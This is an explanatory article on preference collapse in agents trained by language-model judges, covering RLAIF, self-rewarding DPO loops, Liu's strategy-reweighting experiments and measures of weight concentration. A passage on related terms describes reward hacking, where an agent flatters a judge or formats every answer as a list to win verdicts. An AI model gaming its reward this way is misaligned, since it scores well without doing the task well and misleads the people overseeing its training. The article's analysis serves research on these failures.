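# Preference collapse when a language model's own judgements train an agent

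## How an agent is trained on a language model's verdicts

Preference collapse occurs when an AI agent's choices concentrate on one option more than the option's merit or the strength of the preference for it warrants. It can arise in a training loop where, for each new task, a language model writes two answers, a language model acting as judge picks the better one, and the agent shifts slightly towards the winner. "Agent" here means only the system that chooses how to tackle each task. The judge (called the "evaluator" in some papers) may be a separate model or the one that wrote the answers.

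### Why a model does the judging

Developers used to rely on people to compare a model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and training then pushes the model towards answers of the preferred kind. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that one comparison costs about 67 cents when a person makes it, based on Google Cloud's rate of 11 cents per 50 words, and 6 cents when a language model does. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the model, so the ratio is rough, but the model is almost certainly cheaper.

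Replacing the person with a model turns RLHF into RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers the first answer with the probability that a model does. A 2025 textbook with the same title gives the rule of thumb that human data is noisy but not very biased, while a model's labels tend to be biased but not very noisy. In a fixed dataset, noise largely averages out as the number of comparisons grows, but bias does not, because it shifts the labels in the same direction each time.

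The other reason for using a model as the judge is that many tasks have no mechanical test. Training adjusts the agent to raise a number called the reward. For some tasks a mechanical test can supply a verifiable reward, by checking that a sum matches the known answer or that a program passes its tests. No such test exists for a letter of condolence. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats model judges as a way to extend the success of verifiable rewards to such tasks. Even where a right answer exists, a simple rule may fail to recognise it in an unfamiliar form. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 mathematical answers on which a rule-based checker and OpenAI's model o3 disagreed, and o3 was right in 94% of them.

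Researchers have to test separately whether a model's verdicts match what people would have said. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports an early test. In it, 58 people (mostly graduate students) and a set of model judges compared the answers that six models gave to 80 questions, and the researchers measured how often the model judges agreed with the people.

### One round

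In 2026, Zewen Liu of the Qilu Institute of Technology in China ran a series of experiments on agents that learn from a judge in this way. *EPC* (2026), a protocol paper with anonymised authors, describes the procedure step by step.

The agent has a list of eleven strategies. Each is a short instruction placed before the task, such as "Derive from first principles" or "Think outside the box". Each strategy has a weight, which is the probability that the agent picks it. The weights sum to one, so when they are equal, each strategy has about a 9% chance of being picked.

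In each round, the agent is given a task and draws a strategy at random from the list. A language model, the executor, then writes two answers, one under the drawn strategy and the other under a fixed baseline strategy, which in these experiments is "step by step". Every strategy is therefore compared with the same baseline. The baseline is also on the list, so the agent occasionally draws it, and the executor then writes both answers under the same instruction.

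The judge receives the task and the two answers and replies with a letter, A or B, which is called the pairwise verdict. The protocol's prompt labels each answer with the name of its strategy, gives the first 300 characters of each, and asks for the letter alone. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, measured "step by step" answers at 1,428 characters on average, so a judge with this prompt would see about the first fifth of such an answer. A more careful prompt, in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), tells the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, though the judge may still be influenced by them.

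The agent updates its weights in the last step of the round. A win counts as a reward of 1 and a loss as 0. The weight of the drawn strategy goes up after a win and down after a loss (the papers differ on whether the step is an addition or a multiplication), and the agent then rescales all the weights so that they again sum to one. If the judge's reply is neither A nor B, the round counts as a tie and the agent skips the update. The verdict directly changes only the drawn strategy's weight, and the others change only through the rescaling. After a loss, every other strategy therefore gains a little weight, including those that played no part in the round, and the baseline gets no extra credit for having won.

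In self-evaluation, one model serves as both executor and judge. Liu (2026), in *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse*, used DeepSeek-chat in both roles, and in other runs had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge DeepSeek-chat's answers. The self-evaluation experiment had 30 repetitions of four 30-round phases, or 3,600 rounds in total. Each round took three calls to the model, for about 10,800 calls at an estimated cost of 15 dollars.

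### Changing the weights or changing the model

The loop needs so little computation because it doesn't change the language model's parameters, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the model writes. Everything the agent learns is stored in eleven weights, and resetting them to equal values erases the training. Liu calls the method a "parameter-free stochastic bandit", after the gambler's problem of finding out which of several slot machines pays best.

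The second kind of loop retrains the parameters on the verdicts. It grew out of RLHF, whose usual pipeline Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single number, so that the answers people preferred tend to get the higher ones. A common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, links the gap between two rewards to the chance of winning. Equal rewards mean even odds, and a gap of 1 means that the better answer wins about 73% of the time. Training then adjusts the language model $\pi$ to make this quantity as large as possible:

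$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to task $x$, and the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a copy of the model from just before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

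Suppose the reference model writes half its answers as numbered lists and half as plain paragraphs, and the answers differ in no other way. If the trained model writes 90% lists, its divergence from the reference model is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.037, so the change improves the training objective if it raises the average reward by more than that. For a model that writes only lists, the penalty is 0.069. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to preserve variety by preventing "mode-collapse to single high-reward answers". The example suggests that it protects variety fairly weakly when $\beta$ is small.

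Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the objective above has an exact solution, from which one can write the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Training can then work directly on pairs. Write $\rho(y)$ for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer $y$, divided by the probability that the reference model gives to it. For a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

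$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In words, training makes the winner likelier than it was under the reference model and the loser less likely, with the strongest push on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Say the reference model gives the winner a probability of 2% and the loser 3%, and training swaps the two. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value of $\sigma$ has then crept from 50% to 52%, so plenty of pressure remains. The verdict enters only as a label for which answer won. A narrow win and a walkover look the same.

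None of this machinery depends on who supplies the verdicts. The term RLAIF comes from Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published in 2022. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, then made the model its own judge. Earlier work had already run DPO in repeated rounds, but with a fixed, external reward model. Yuan and colleagues began with Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, and tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of answering and 1,630 examples of grading. From there the model produced its own training data:

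1. It wrote four answers to a new task.
2. It marked each answer out of five, three times over, and the researchers took the average.
3. The best and the worst answer became a pair, unless their marks were equal.
4. DPO on those pairs produced the next model, which wrote and marked the answers of the next round.

The first pass used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The judge marks each answer separately rather than comparing two directly, and the pairs are built from those marks. The marking scheme gives its fourth point to an answer that is, among other things, "well-organized", so it rewards presentation by design.

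Here, unlike in Liu's loop, both the judge and the reference model change during training. The judge changes whenever the executor does because they are the same model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which the model's own log-probability for an answer replaces the written mark, and each round's model becomes the reference for the next. The KL penalty then limits how far the model moves in one round but does not directly limit how far it moves over many rounds.

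Later work has changed most parts of the recipe. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) extends the judging to individual steps of mathematical reasoning, an area where the original method did poorly. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes losing answers from the initial model so that they stay distinct from the winning ones. By March 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues, who include several of the original self-rewarding researchers, had split the roles of judge and learner between two models again. They train one language model to judge, using verifiable rewards, and then use its comparisons to train another.

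### Two methods called "test-time reinforcement learning"

Liu calls the reweighting of strategies test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, where "test time" means the period after ordinary training when a model is in use. An older and better-known method has the same name but works quite differently. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a model answer the same unlabelled question 64 times and treat the most common final answer as if it were correct. If that answer is "12", every response ending in 12 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, and training adjusts the model's parameters accordingly. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 12.9% to 40.2%.

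That method has no judge and no list of strategies. Its reward depends only on the final answer, so a preference for a certain layout can't directly affect it. The obvious danger is that it rewards a popular wrong answer. Because of these differences, a result about one method is not evidence about the other, even though both are called TTRL. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still uses the term for the majority-vote method. *Calibrating the Evaluator* (Liu, 2026) contains both meanings, since it cites majority-vote research as TTRL literature while describing an agent that adapts "without parameter updates".

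### An agent with five ways of answering

Suppose an agent answers everyday questions in one of five ways: numbered steps, a single line, an analogy, an appeal to evidence, or a derivation from first principles. Each strategy starts with a weight of 0.2, and numbered steps is the baseline. All five always reach the right answer, so none has more merit than another. The judge slightly "prefers" numbered steps, which means only that it picks a numbered answer over an equally correct answer of another kind 55 times in 100.

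Suppose the question is when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. The agent samples the single-line format. The executor writes "16:15" in that format and, under the baseline, three numbered steps that end in 16:15. The judge prefers the second answer, so the weight of the single-line format falls below 0.2, and rescaling raises the other four weights by equal amounts.

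Over many such rounds, the single line, the analogy, the evidence and the derivation each win 45% of their comparisons. Numbered steps win 50%, because whenever the agent draws them the opponent is also a numbered answer, so the lean favours neither. A person reading the verdicts one at a time would be unlikely to notice this five-point difference.

In a loop that retrains parameters, the same verdict about the train would become a DPO pair, with the numbered answer as winner and "16:15" as loser. Training on many such pairs makes the model more likely to use numbered lists in anything it writes, including replies to questions without a strategy prefix. If the model is also its own judge, the retrained model judges the next round.

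## What counts as preference collapse

Under the definition of preference collapse, either an option's merit or the strength of the preference for it can justify an agent in picking it nearly every time. In arithmetic, the justification is merit, because whether a method gives right answers doesn't depend on what the judge prefers. In matters of taste, the justification is how strongly the agent's users prefer the option, and a judge's verdicts are only evidence of that. The term has two separate uses, one for each standard.

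### Where the term comes from

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, used the term "preference collapse" for models whose parameters developers retrain on human preferences. They were concerned with whether a model keeps the proportions in which people hold those preferences. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, a model that favours apples 90% of the time exaggerates the preference. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the model favours one side close to 100% of the time and the minority view practically disappears. Another of their examples is a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know how its customers split, which it can't learn from a model that always names the favourite.

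Xiao and colleagues show that preference collapse can happen even if the reward model used as the judge reproduces human preferences perfectly, because the KL penalty ties the trained model to a reference model that may already strongly favour some responses over others.

Liu (2026) uses "evaluator preference collapse" to describe what happens when an agent's strategy weights concentrate on the strategies its judge prefers. In the main example, with GPT-4o as judge, "step by step" ended up with 48.4% of the weight, compared with an equal share of 9%. Liu distinguishes "merited" from "biased" concentration, but concedes that an index of how unequal the weights are can't be used to tell the two apart.

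The abbreviation EPC has two meanings. In Liu's audit of late June 2026 it still stood for Evaluator Preference Collapse, but in the later protocol paper *EPC* it stands for Evaluator Preference Coupling. Coupling is the extent to which training on one kind of task carries over to another, which is a different property from concentration. In the audit, Liu also uses "collapse" for coupling that falls to zero in more than half the repetitions. The audit's statement that self-evaluation "consistently collapses" is therefore about coupling and does not mean that the agent kept narrowing to one strategy.

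In both the 2024 and the 2026 use, training turns a tendency into something close to a rule. Xiao and colleagues describe probability concentrating on particular answers to a question, while Liu describes weight concentrating on strategies that the agent applies across many tasks. Liu mainly suspects the judge, so a better judge should help there, but the collapse that Xiao and colleagues describe happens even with a perfect judge.

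### Similar terms

Mode collapse means that a model produces few distinct outputs where many are possible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) mentions the name Elara, which is characteristic of stories by Google's Gemma models. It also cites a finding that, after preference training, 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, drew answers that all meant the same thing. Such agreement may be appropriate on a question of fact, so mode collapse needs a standard of comparison too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares small models with the artificial language they were trained on, to see whether each model is less varied than the language (mode collapse) or more varied (over-dispersion).

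Mode collapse can occur without a judge or even a preference. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites research in which models tuned to follow instructions kept giving the same answer when asked to draw at random, although they could describe the right distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the usual training objective itself. Conversely, an agent can settle on one strategy while its outputs stay varied. For example, it may answer every question with a numbered list, while the contents of those lists differ widely.

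Model collapse is the decay of models trained on text generated by other models or by earlier versions of themselves. *Context Collapse* (2026) refers to eight definitions of the term, including a rapid loss of performance, a shrinking variety of outputs and the appearance of data unlike anything real. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on this confusion, the same results can count as model collapse for one researcher and not for another. The usual explanation for model collapse is that models copy their training data imperfectly. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists errors from limited samples and from the model's limited ability to represent and learn a distribution. A self-rewarding model, which trains on its own answers, could suffer both model collapse and preference collapse. Liu's agent can't suffer model collapse because its language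 model's parameters never change.

Output entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. It falls whenever the model becomes more certain, including when it learns the right answer, so a fall is at most a symptom of collapse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to track entropy together with the share of distinct word sequences and the spread of rewards, and to suspect collapse when all three drop at once. This is a sensible warning sign, but all three could also drop in an agent that was just getting better at arithmetic.

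Reward hacking is closer to Liu's use of the term. An agent hacks its reward when it scores well without doing the task well. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) traces several forms of reward hacking to the gap between quality and the proxy used to measure it. Hacking and collapse can occur together, as when an agent turns everything into a numbered list because the judge rewards lists. An agent that finds a dozen different ways to flatter the judge is hacking without collapse. Collapse occurs without hacking in the case of the perfect reward model, where the reward is right but the trained model still doesn't reflect minority preferences.

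Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use "default collapse" to mean that a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular one. They distinguish this from a loss of steerability, where the model can no longer take another perspective even on request. For example, a model may recommend recipes with meat by default but switch when the user mentions being vegan. Their experiments, which trained models towards one side of a value disagreement, produced both problems, but neither implies the other. In Liu's loop, only the default can collapse. Training doesn't change the executor, so anyone who puts "Think outside the box" before the task gets the same kind of answer as before training.

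### Four test cases

Suppose an agent does long multiplication. One of its methods is right 98% of the time and the others about 70%, and the agent always uses the reliable one. This is merited concentration rather than preference collapse, because the agent doesn't use the method more than its merit warrants. A much smaller gap would justify the same behaviour, as long as it was real, because an agent that sometimes uses a worse method gets fewer answers right. The reason the agent came to favour the method doesn't matter either. If the judge liked it only for its neat layout, the agent was lucky, but the concentration is still merited. Liu proposes checking this by comparing how often a strategy wins with how often it gets the answer right. Here the reliable method should rank first on both measures.

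The second agent writes letters, recipes and stories, all as numbered lists. This is collapse because the lists aren't justified on merit, which is again the test. A list suits a recipe but ruins a letter of condolence. It would still be collapse if a judge picked the list 95 times in 100, unless readers had the same preference. If the agent wrote only recipes, always using lists would be fine.

Liu's experiments may be closer to this case than the names of the strategies suggest. In a check of 60 answers, pairs written under the same strategy overlapped in wording only slightly more than pairs written under different strategies (0.066 against 0.061, on a scale from 0 to 1). The "step by step" strategy did make answers longer and more list-like. Liu concludes that the judge reacted more to format and style than to different ways of reasoning.

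A harder case is one where a judge prefers A to B by 51 to 49 and the agent always picks A. Xiao and colleagues use these figures to show that if training maximises the reward with nothing to restrain it, the model gives A every time, because A's reward is slightly higher. If A and B are equally good and the split reflects people's tastes, always choosing A is collapse, because a two-point margin warrants a nearly even split. If the figures were instead the shares of problems that two methods solve, always choosing A would be justified, as with the multiplication.

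Even in matters of taste, always picking A is sensible when the agent answers each user once and can't tell which user it has. Suppose 51% of users want A and 49% want B. Always answering A satisfies 51% of them, while answering A 51% of the time and B 49% of the time satisfies 0.51² + 0.49², or 50.02%. Mixing is better once users can ask again. With two independent tries, the mixed agent gives about 75% of users what they want at least once, while the agent that always answers A still satisfies 51% and fails the same users every time. Mixing is also better when someone uses the answers to learn what people want, as the restaurant chain does.

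The 49% can reflect real differences between people or just noise. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that current training treats disagreement as noise, even though much of it comes from people who want different things. A user with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. As an example of a split that really is noise, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes two synonyms between which a person has no strong preference. Always picking the same synonym makes a model's prose more monotonous, and the paper considers this variation worth preserving. Both examples count as collapse under the definition, though only the first is unfair to anyone.

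In the last case, the judge has no preference and the strategies are equally good. One strategy wins its first few comparisons by luck, so the agent draws it more often and eventually uses it for nearly everything. This is also collapse, because neither merit nor preference favours the strategy. The definition doesn't require a biased judge or any other particular cause. Liu's phrase "evaluator preference collapse" doesn't describe this case well, because the evaluator has no preference, but the case is a real possibility in Liu's own experiments. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) replaced the judges of a group of agents with coin flips, and the agents' weights shifted about as far as they had under real judges (0.169 against 0.149 on average, relative to where they started).

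### Is concentration bad in itself?

There is a good case for consistency. Liu suggests that in medical diagnosis or legal reasoning, an agent that sticks to one strategy may be more reliable because it produces fewer contradictory or speculative answers. Dierking and colleagues point out that this kind of training is meant to narrow behaviour, making good behaviour dependable and bad behaviour rare. A narrow default is also useful when the model knows nothing about the user. And narrowing needn't reduce accuracy. GPT-4o solved four of ten programming problems both before and after Liu put it through a chain of agents that judged one another, although a test of ten problems would reveal only a large change.

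Whether a model's answers should vary depends on the task. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort tasks into eight types by which differences between answers would be meaningful to a user. The question of which Spanish-speaking country is the largest has one right answer, so variety would be an error. A request to name any Spanish-speaking country has many right answers. A request for a joke has no right answer, so a model that always tells a knock-knock joke is of little use. To test the scheme, they had 22 people label 105 pairs of answers as the same or meaningfully different. Judgements by language models using the scheme correlated closely with the people's labels (0.93), while a count of differences in vocabulary did worse (0.67).

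Knowing more than one method can be valuable even when a problem has only one right answer. For example, an agent can count the divisors of 196 by listing them or by working from the prime factors, and both methods give nine. An agent that knows only one method will tend to fail on the same problems however often it tries, whereas an agent that knows two can use the second to catch mistakes in the first. However, in the planning tasks of *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a KL penalty that preserved some diversity also lowered accuracy on the training tasks. The penalty helped on new tasks if the original model was already capable, but could hold back learning if the model was weak.

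Consistency and variety conflict less than they seem to when users differ. A vegan wants vegan recipes every time, while another user may want none. An agent that can identify the user can be entirely consistent with each one and still vary a great deal overall.

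## How to measure concentration on one strategy

Concentration is easy to measure in an agent that only reweights a list of strategies, because everything it has learned is in the weights. Liu published the full set of weights from one run with GPT-4o as judge. "Step by step" had a weight of 0.484, citing evidence had 0.192, three others had 0.060 each, and the remaining six had 0.034, 0.033, 0.027, 0.021, 0.020 and 0.010. The weights add up to 1.001 because of rounding.

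The simplest measure is the top strategy's share, which is 48.4% here. It doesn't depend on how the remaining weight is divided, so it would be the same whether a second strategy held 48% or the other ten held about 5% each.

### Measures of a single set of weights

The Herfindahl index uses all the weights. For $K$ strategies with weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$, it is the sum of the squares:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i^2$$

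The sum of the squared weights equals the chance that the agent picks the same strategy for two separate tasks. Economists use it for market shares, and ecologists call it the Simpson index. For Liu's weights it is 0.286, so the agent picks the same strategy for two tasks about 29% of the time, compared with 9% under equal weights. The strategy with the largest weight contributes 0.234 of the 0.286.

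The reciprocal, $1/H$, is an effective number of strategies, here 3.5. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains an effective number as the number of equally common types that would be as diverse as the actual mixture. The agent has eleven strategies but is about as concentrated as one that divides its tasks evenly among three or four.

Shannon entropy gives small weights more influence:

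$$S = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \ln w_i$$

Entropy runs from 0, when one strategy has all the weight, to $\ln K$, when the weights are equal. Liu's weights have an entropy of 1.70, out of a possible 2.40. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy also gives an effective number of strategies, here 5.5.

The two effective numbers differ because the nine smaller strategies supply about 60% of the entropy but only about 5% of the Herfindahl index. Both belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers, for which *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) gives the general formula:

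$$D_q = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

A higher order $q$ gives more weight to the dominant strategies. Order 0 counts the strategies in use, which gives 11 for this agent. The entropy version is the limit as $q$ approaches 1 and gives 5.5 effective strategies, while the Herfindahl version is order 2 and gives 3.5. As $q$ grows without limit, the result approaches 1 divided by the top share, or 2.1. A developer can choose a high order if the main worry is the favourite taking over, or a low order if it is rare strategies disappearing. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatise on these measures, warns against attaching too much importance to a single number.

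Liu's own measure, the Preference Collapse Index (PCI), is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. It looks unrelated to the Herfindahl index but contains the same information once $K$ is known. Since the weights sum to one, their mean is $1/K$. Their variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, or $H/K - 1/K^2$. Dividing by the squared mean gives

$$\mathrm{PCI}^2 = KH - 1$$

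Liu's printed weights give a PCI of 1.462, which differs from the reported 1.464 because of rounding. This calculation divides by $K$ when averaging the squared deviations. Many statistics programs divide by $K-1$ by default, which would give 1.53, so anyone reproducing the figure needs to know which version Liu used.

| Measure | Equal weights | Liu's weights | All weight on one strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
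| Top share | 0.091 | 0.484 | 1 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.091 | 0.286 | 1 |
| Shannon entropy | 2.40 | 1.70 | 0 |
| Effective number (Herfindahl) | 11 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Effective number (entropy) | 11 | 5.5 | 1 |
| PCI | 0 | 1.46 | 3.16 |

### Comparing agents with different numbers of strategies

The Herfindahl index can't exceed 1, so the PCI can't exceed $\sqrt{K-1}$. That is 3.16 for eleven strategies and 2 for five. (Liu's loop stops any weight from falling below 0.001, which lowers the practical maximum for eleven strategies to about 3.13.)

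Comparing PCI values is therefore misleading when the lists differ in length. An agent with three strategies that only ever uses one of them has a PCI of 1.41. That is lower than the 1.46 of Liu's agent, which uses its favourite for less than half its tasks. If the favourite has 80% of the weight and the other strategies share the rest equally, the PCI is 1.5 with five strategies and 2.47 with eleven. Adding a strategy that the agent never uses also raises the PCI. A twelfth strategy of this kind would take Liu's agent from 1.46 to 1.56, whereas its effective number would stay at 3.5.

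Liu makes such a comparison in *Contagion Networks*. The agents there had five strategies, and after judging their own answers they had PCIs between 0.185 and 0.340. Liu compares these figures with the GPT-4o-judged agent's 1.464 and concludes that DeepSeek is a more balanced judge than GPT-4o. The effective number of strategies, $K/(1+\mathrm{PCI}^2)$, allows a fairer comparison. It was between 4.5 and 4.8 out of 5 for the five-strategy agents, and 3.5 out of 11 for the GPT-4o-judged agent. The five-strategy agents were therefore closer to equal weights, but this doesn't establish that the judge was the reason, because the experiments also differed in their number of rounds (20 against 16) and in their update rule, which in *Contagion Networks* changed the weights of both the winner and the loser.

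Reporting the effective number together with $K$ is clearer than dividing each PCI by its maximum. The rescaled index is 0.46 for the GPT-4o-judged agent and at most 0.17 for the others, but it is 0 both for an agent that splits its tasks evenly between two strategies and for one that splits them evenly among eleven. Liu argues that the PCI has an advantage over entropy because it doesn't depend on the absolute size of the weights, but entropy doesn't either once the weights sum to one.

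### Comparing two sets of weights

Testing whether training on one kind of task changes how an agent handles another requires a different kind of measure. Suppose an agent trained only on visual tasks ends with weights $b$, which are 0.2 on each of five strategies. Another agent, trained first on text and then on the same visual tasks, ends with weights $a$, which are 0.6 on one strategy and 0.1 on each of the other four.

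Half the L1 distance is the easiest measure to interpret:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K} |a_i - b_i|$$

This distance is the share of the weight that would have to move to turn one set into the other. It runs from 0 to 1, and in this example it is 0.4. Liu uses it to compare weights on text and visual tasks, then adds it to the average of the two PCIs to form a combined index. With PCIs of 1.348 and 1.464 and a distance of 0.043, the combined index is 1.449. Since a PCI can reach 3.16 and the distance can't exceed 1, the combined index mostly reflects the PCIs.

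Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares both sets with their average, $m = (a+b)/2$, using the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(a \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, m)$$

The JSD runs from 0 to $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), which it reaches when the two sets have no strategy in common. A JSD that looks small can reflect a considerable change. In the example, 40% of the weight has moved, but the JSD is 0.086, only 12% of the maximum.

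The coupling coefficient is the measure that Liu's papers rely on most:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert a - b \rVert_2}{\lVert b \rVert_2}$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares, so the denominator is the square root of the Herfindahl index of the reference weights $b$. In the example, the numerator and denominator are both 0.447, so the coefficient is 1. If $a$ were the reference, the coefficient would be 0.71, even though the distance between the weights would be the same. Swapping $a$ and $b$ doesn't change the other two measures. The same distance gives a larger coefficient when the reference weights are nearly equal, so differences in the coefficient between judges may come partly from differences in the reference weights.

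For weights that sum to one, the coefficient can't exceed $\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ strategies, or 3.32 for eleven. Liu describes it as unbounded, which is true only in the sense that this limit grows with the number of strategies. The coefficient reaches 3.32 when the reference spreads its weight evenly over ten strategies and the other agent puts everything on the eleventh. Liu also suggests that values above 1 occur when the later weights are more concentrated than the reference, but they can also occur when only the favourite strategy has changed. If one agent always uses "step by step" and another always uses "synthesis", the coefficient is 1.41 even though they are equally concentrated.

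The *EPC* protocol treats a coefficient above 0.5 as substantial coupling and one below 0.2 as weak. It requires researchers to report the coefficient, and also JSD if they have stored the weights. It defends the coefficient by citing a correlation of 0.969 with JSD across 152 pairs of measurements, but that correlation is pushed up by the many cases where both measures are zero. The sample sizes in Liu's audit imply that at least 62 of the 76 repetitions behind those pairs had zero coupling, and both measures are zero whenever two sets of weights are identical. Where there was coupling, the measures could differ considerably on the size of the gap between two judges. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the average coefficient from text to visual tasks was only 8% higher than with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus (1.145 against 1.059), but the reported JSD was 49% higher (0.342 against 0.230).

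### What the weights can't show

None of these numbers shows whether the favourite strategy deserves its place, because the weights don't contain each strategy's rate of correct answers.

A high PCI can also arise by chance. In Liu's simulations, a coin-flip judge produced an average PCI of 0.716 after 16 rounds, so zero is the wrong baseline. Repeating the experiment helps, because a judge with a real preference should tend to produce the same favourite each time, while chance favourites will vary. It is better to calculate the PCI for each run before averaging, and to report which strategy came out on top in each. If eleven runs each ended with all the weight on a different strategy, every run would have a PCI of 3.16, but the averaged weights would be equal and have a PCI of 0.

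The PCI and the plain effective number also treat every strategy on the list as distinct. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), a paper on measures that take similarity into account, lists the requirement that merging two identical types should leave diversity unchanged. If the three strategies with weights of 0.060 each always led to the same answers, counting them as one would reduce the effective number from 3.5 to about 3.3. If all eleven led to the same answers, the agent would have only one way of working, even with equal weights and a PCI of 0.

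Liu tested this by comparing the wording of 60 answers, covering six strategies and ten tasks. The measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Answers overlapped almost as much across strategies (0.061) as within one (0.066). Liu concludes that an answer's content depends mostly on the task and little on the strategy.

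The design makes that conclusion hard to draw. If there was one answer for each combination of strategy and task, then every pair of answers under the same strategy came from different tasks, as did 90% of the pairs under different strategies. Answers about different subjects share few words whatever the strategy, so both averages were bound to be low. A better test would give the executor the same task several times and check whether answers under one strategy resemble each other more than they resemble answers under another. Counting shared words also misses layout, since a numbered list and a paragraph can use the same words. Nobody has established that the eleven strategies are eleven different ways of reasoning, but this check doesn't establish that they are all the same.

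### Measures for retrained models

A model whose parameters change has no list of weights on strategies to inspect. Its possible outputs are whole texts, too many to count, so researchers have to estimate concentration from samples. Output entropy is the entropy of the probability distribution over all the texts a model might write in reply to a prompt. Long answers tend to have more entropy than short ones because each further word adds to the total.

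The branching factor corrects for length. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, divide the entropy of the output by its length $N$ in tokens (words or pieces of words) and raise $e$ to that power:

$$B = \exp\!\Big(\frac{S_{\text{output}}}{N}\Big)$$

The result, called the branching factor, is the effective number of choices for the next token. It comes from the same conversion that gave 5.5 effective strategies, applied to an average step in a text. The estimate used 50 answers per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Models tuned to follow instructions and human preferences had branching factors two to five times lower than the untuned versions. At the start of an answer, the branching factor could drop by as much as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2.

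The branching factor may barely change when a model collapses onto one format. Suppose a model is equally likely to start a 200-token answer as a list or as a paragraph. That choice adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the entropy of the whole answer, but only 0.0035 per token. If training made the model always write lists but left the wording as varied as before, the branching factor would fall by only about 0.35%. Yang and colleagues also kept only the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability at each step, so a model that starts with a list marker 92% of the time would count as always doing so. The branching factor usually falls as an answer goes on, so a model can have a lower average just because it writes longer answers.

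The branching factor can even rise while a model's behaviour narrows. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism, then used DPO to train them repeatedly to prefer their own recent outputs. As the trait grew stronger, the branching factor at first rose, because the models were finding more varied ways to express the same attitude. It fell in the runs where the text became much less coherent.

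Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a given text, is an imperfect measure of concentration. Yang and colleagues point out that it measures how well a model fits a reference text, not how varied the model's own outputs are. It also drops when a text becomes repetitive, since repetition is easy to predict. Roe and colleagues therefore also calculated it on short blocks without the preceding text.

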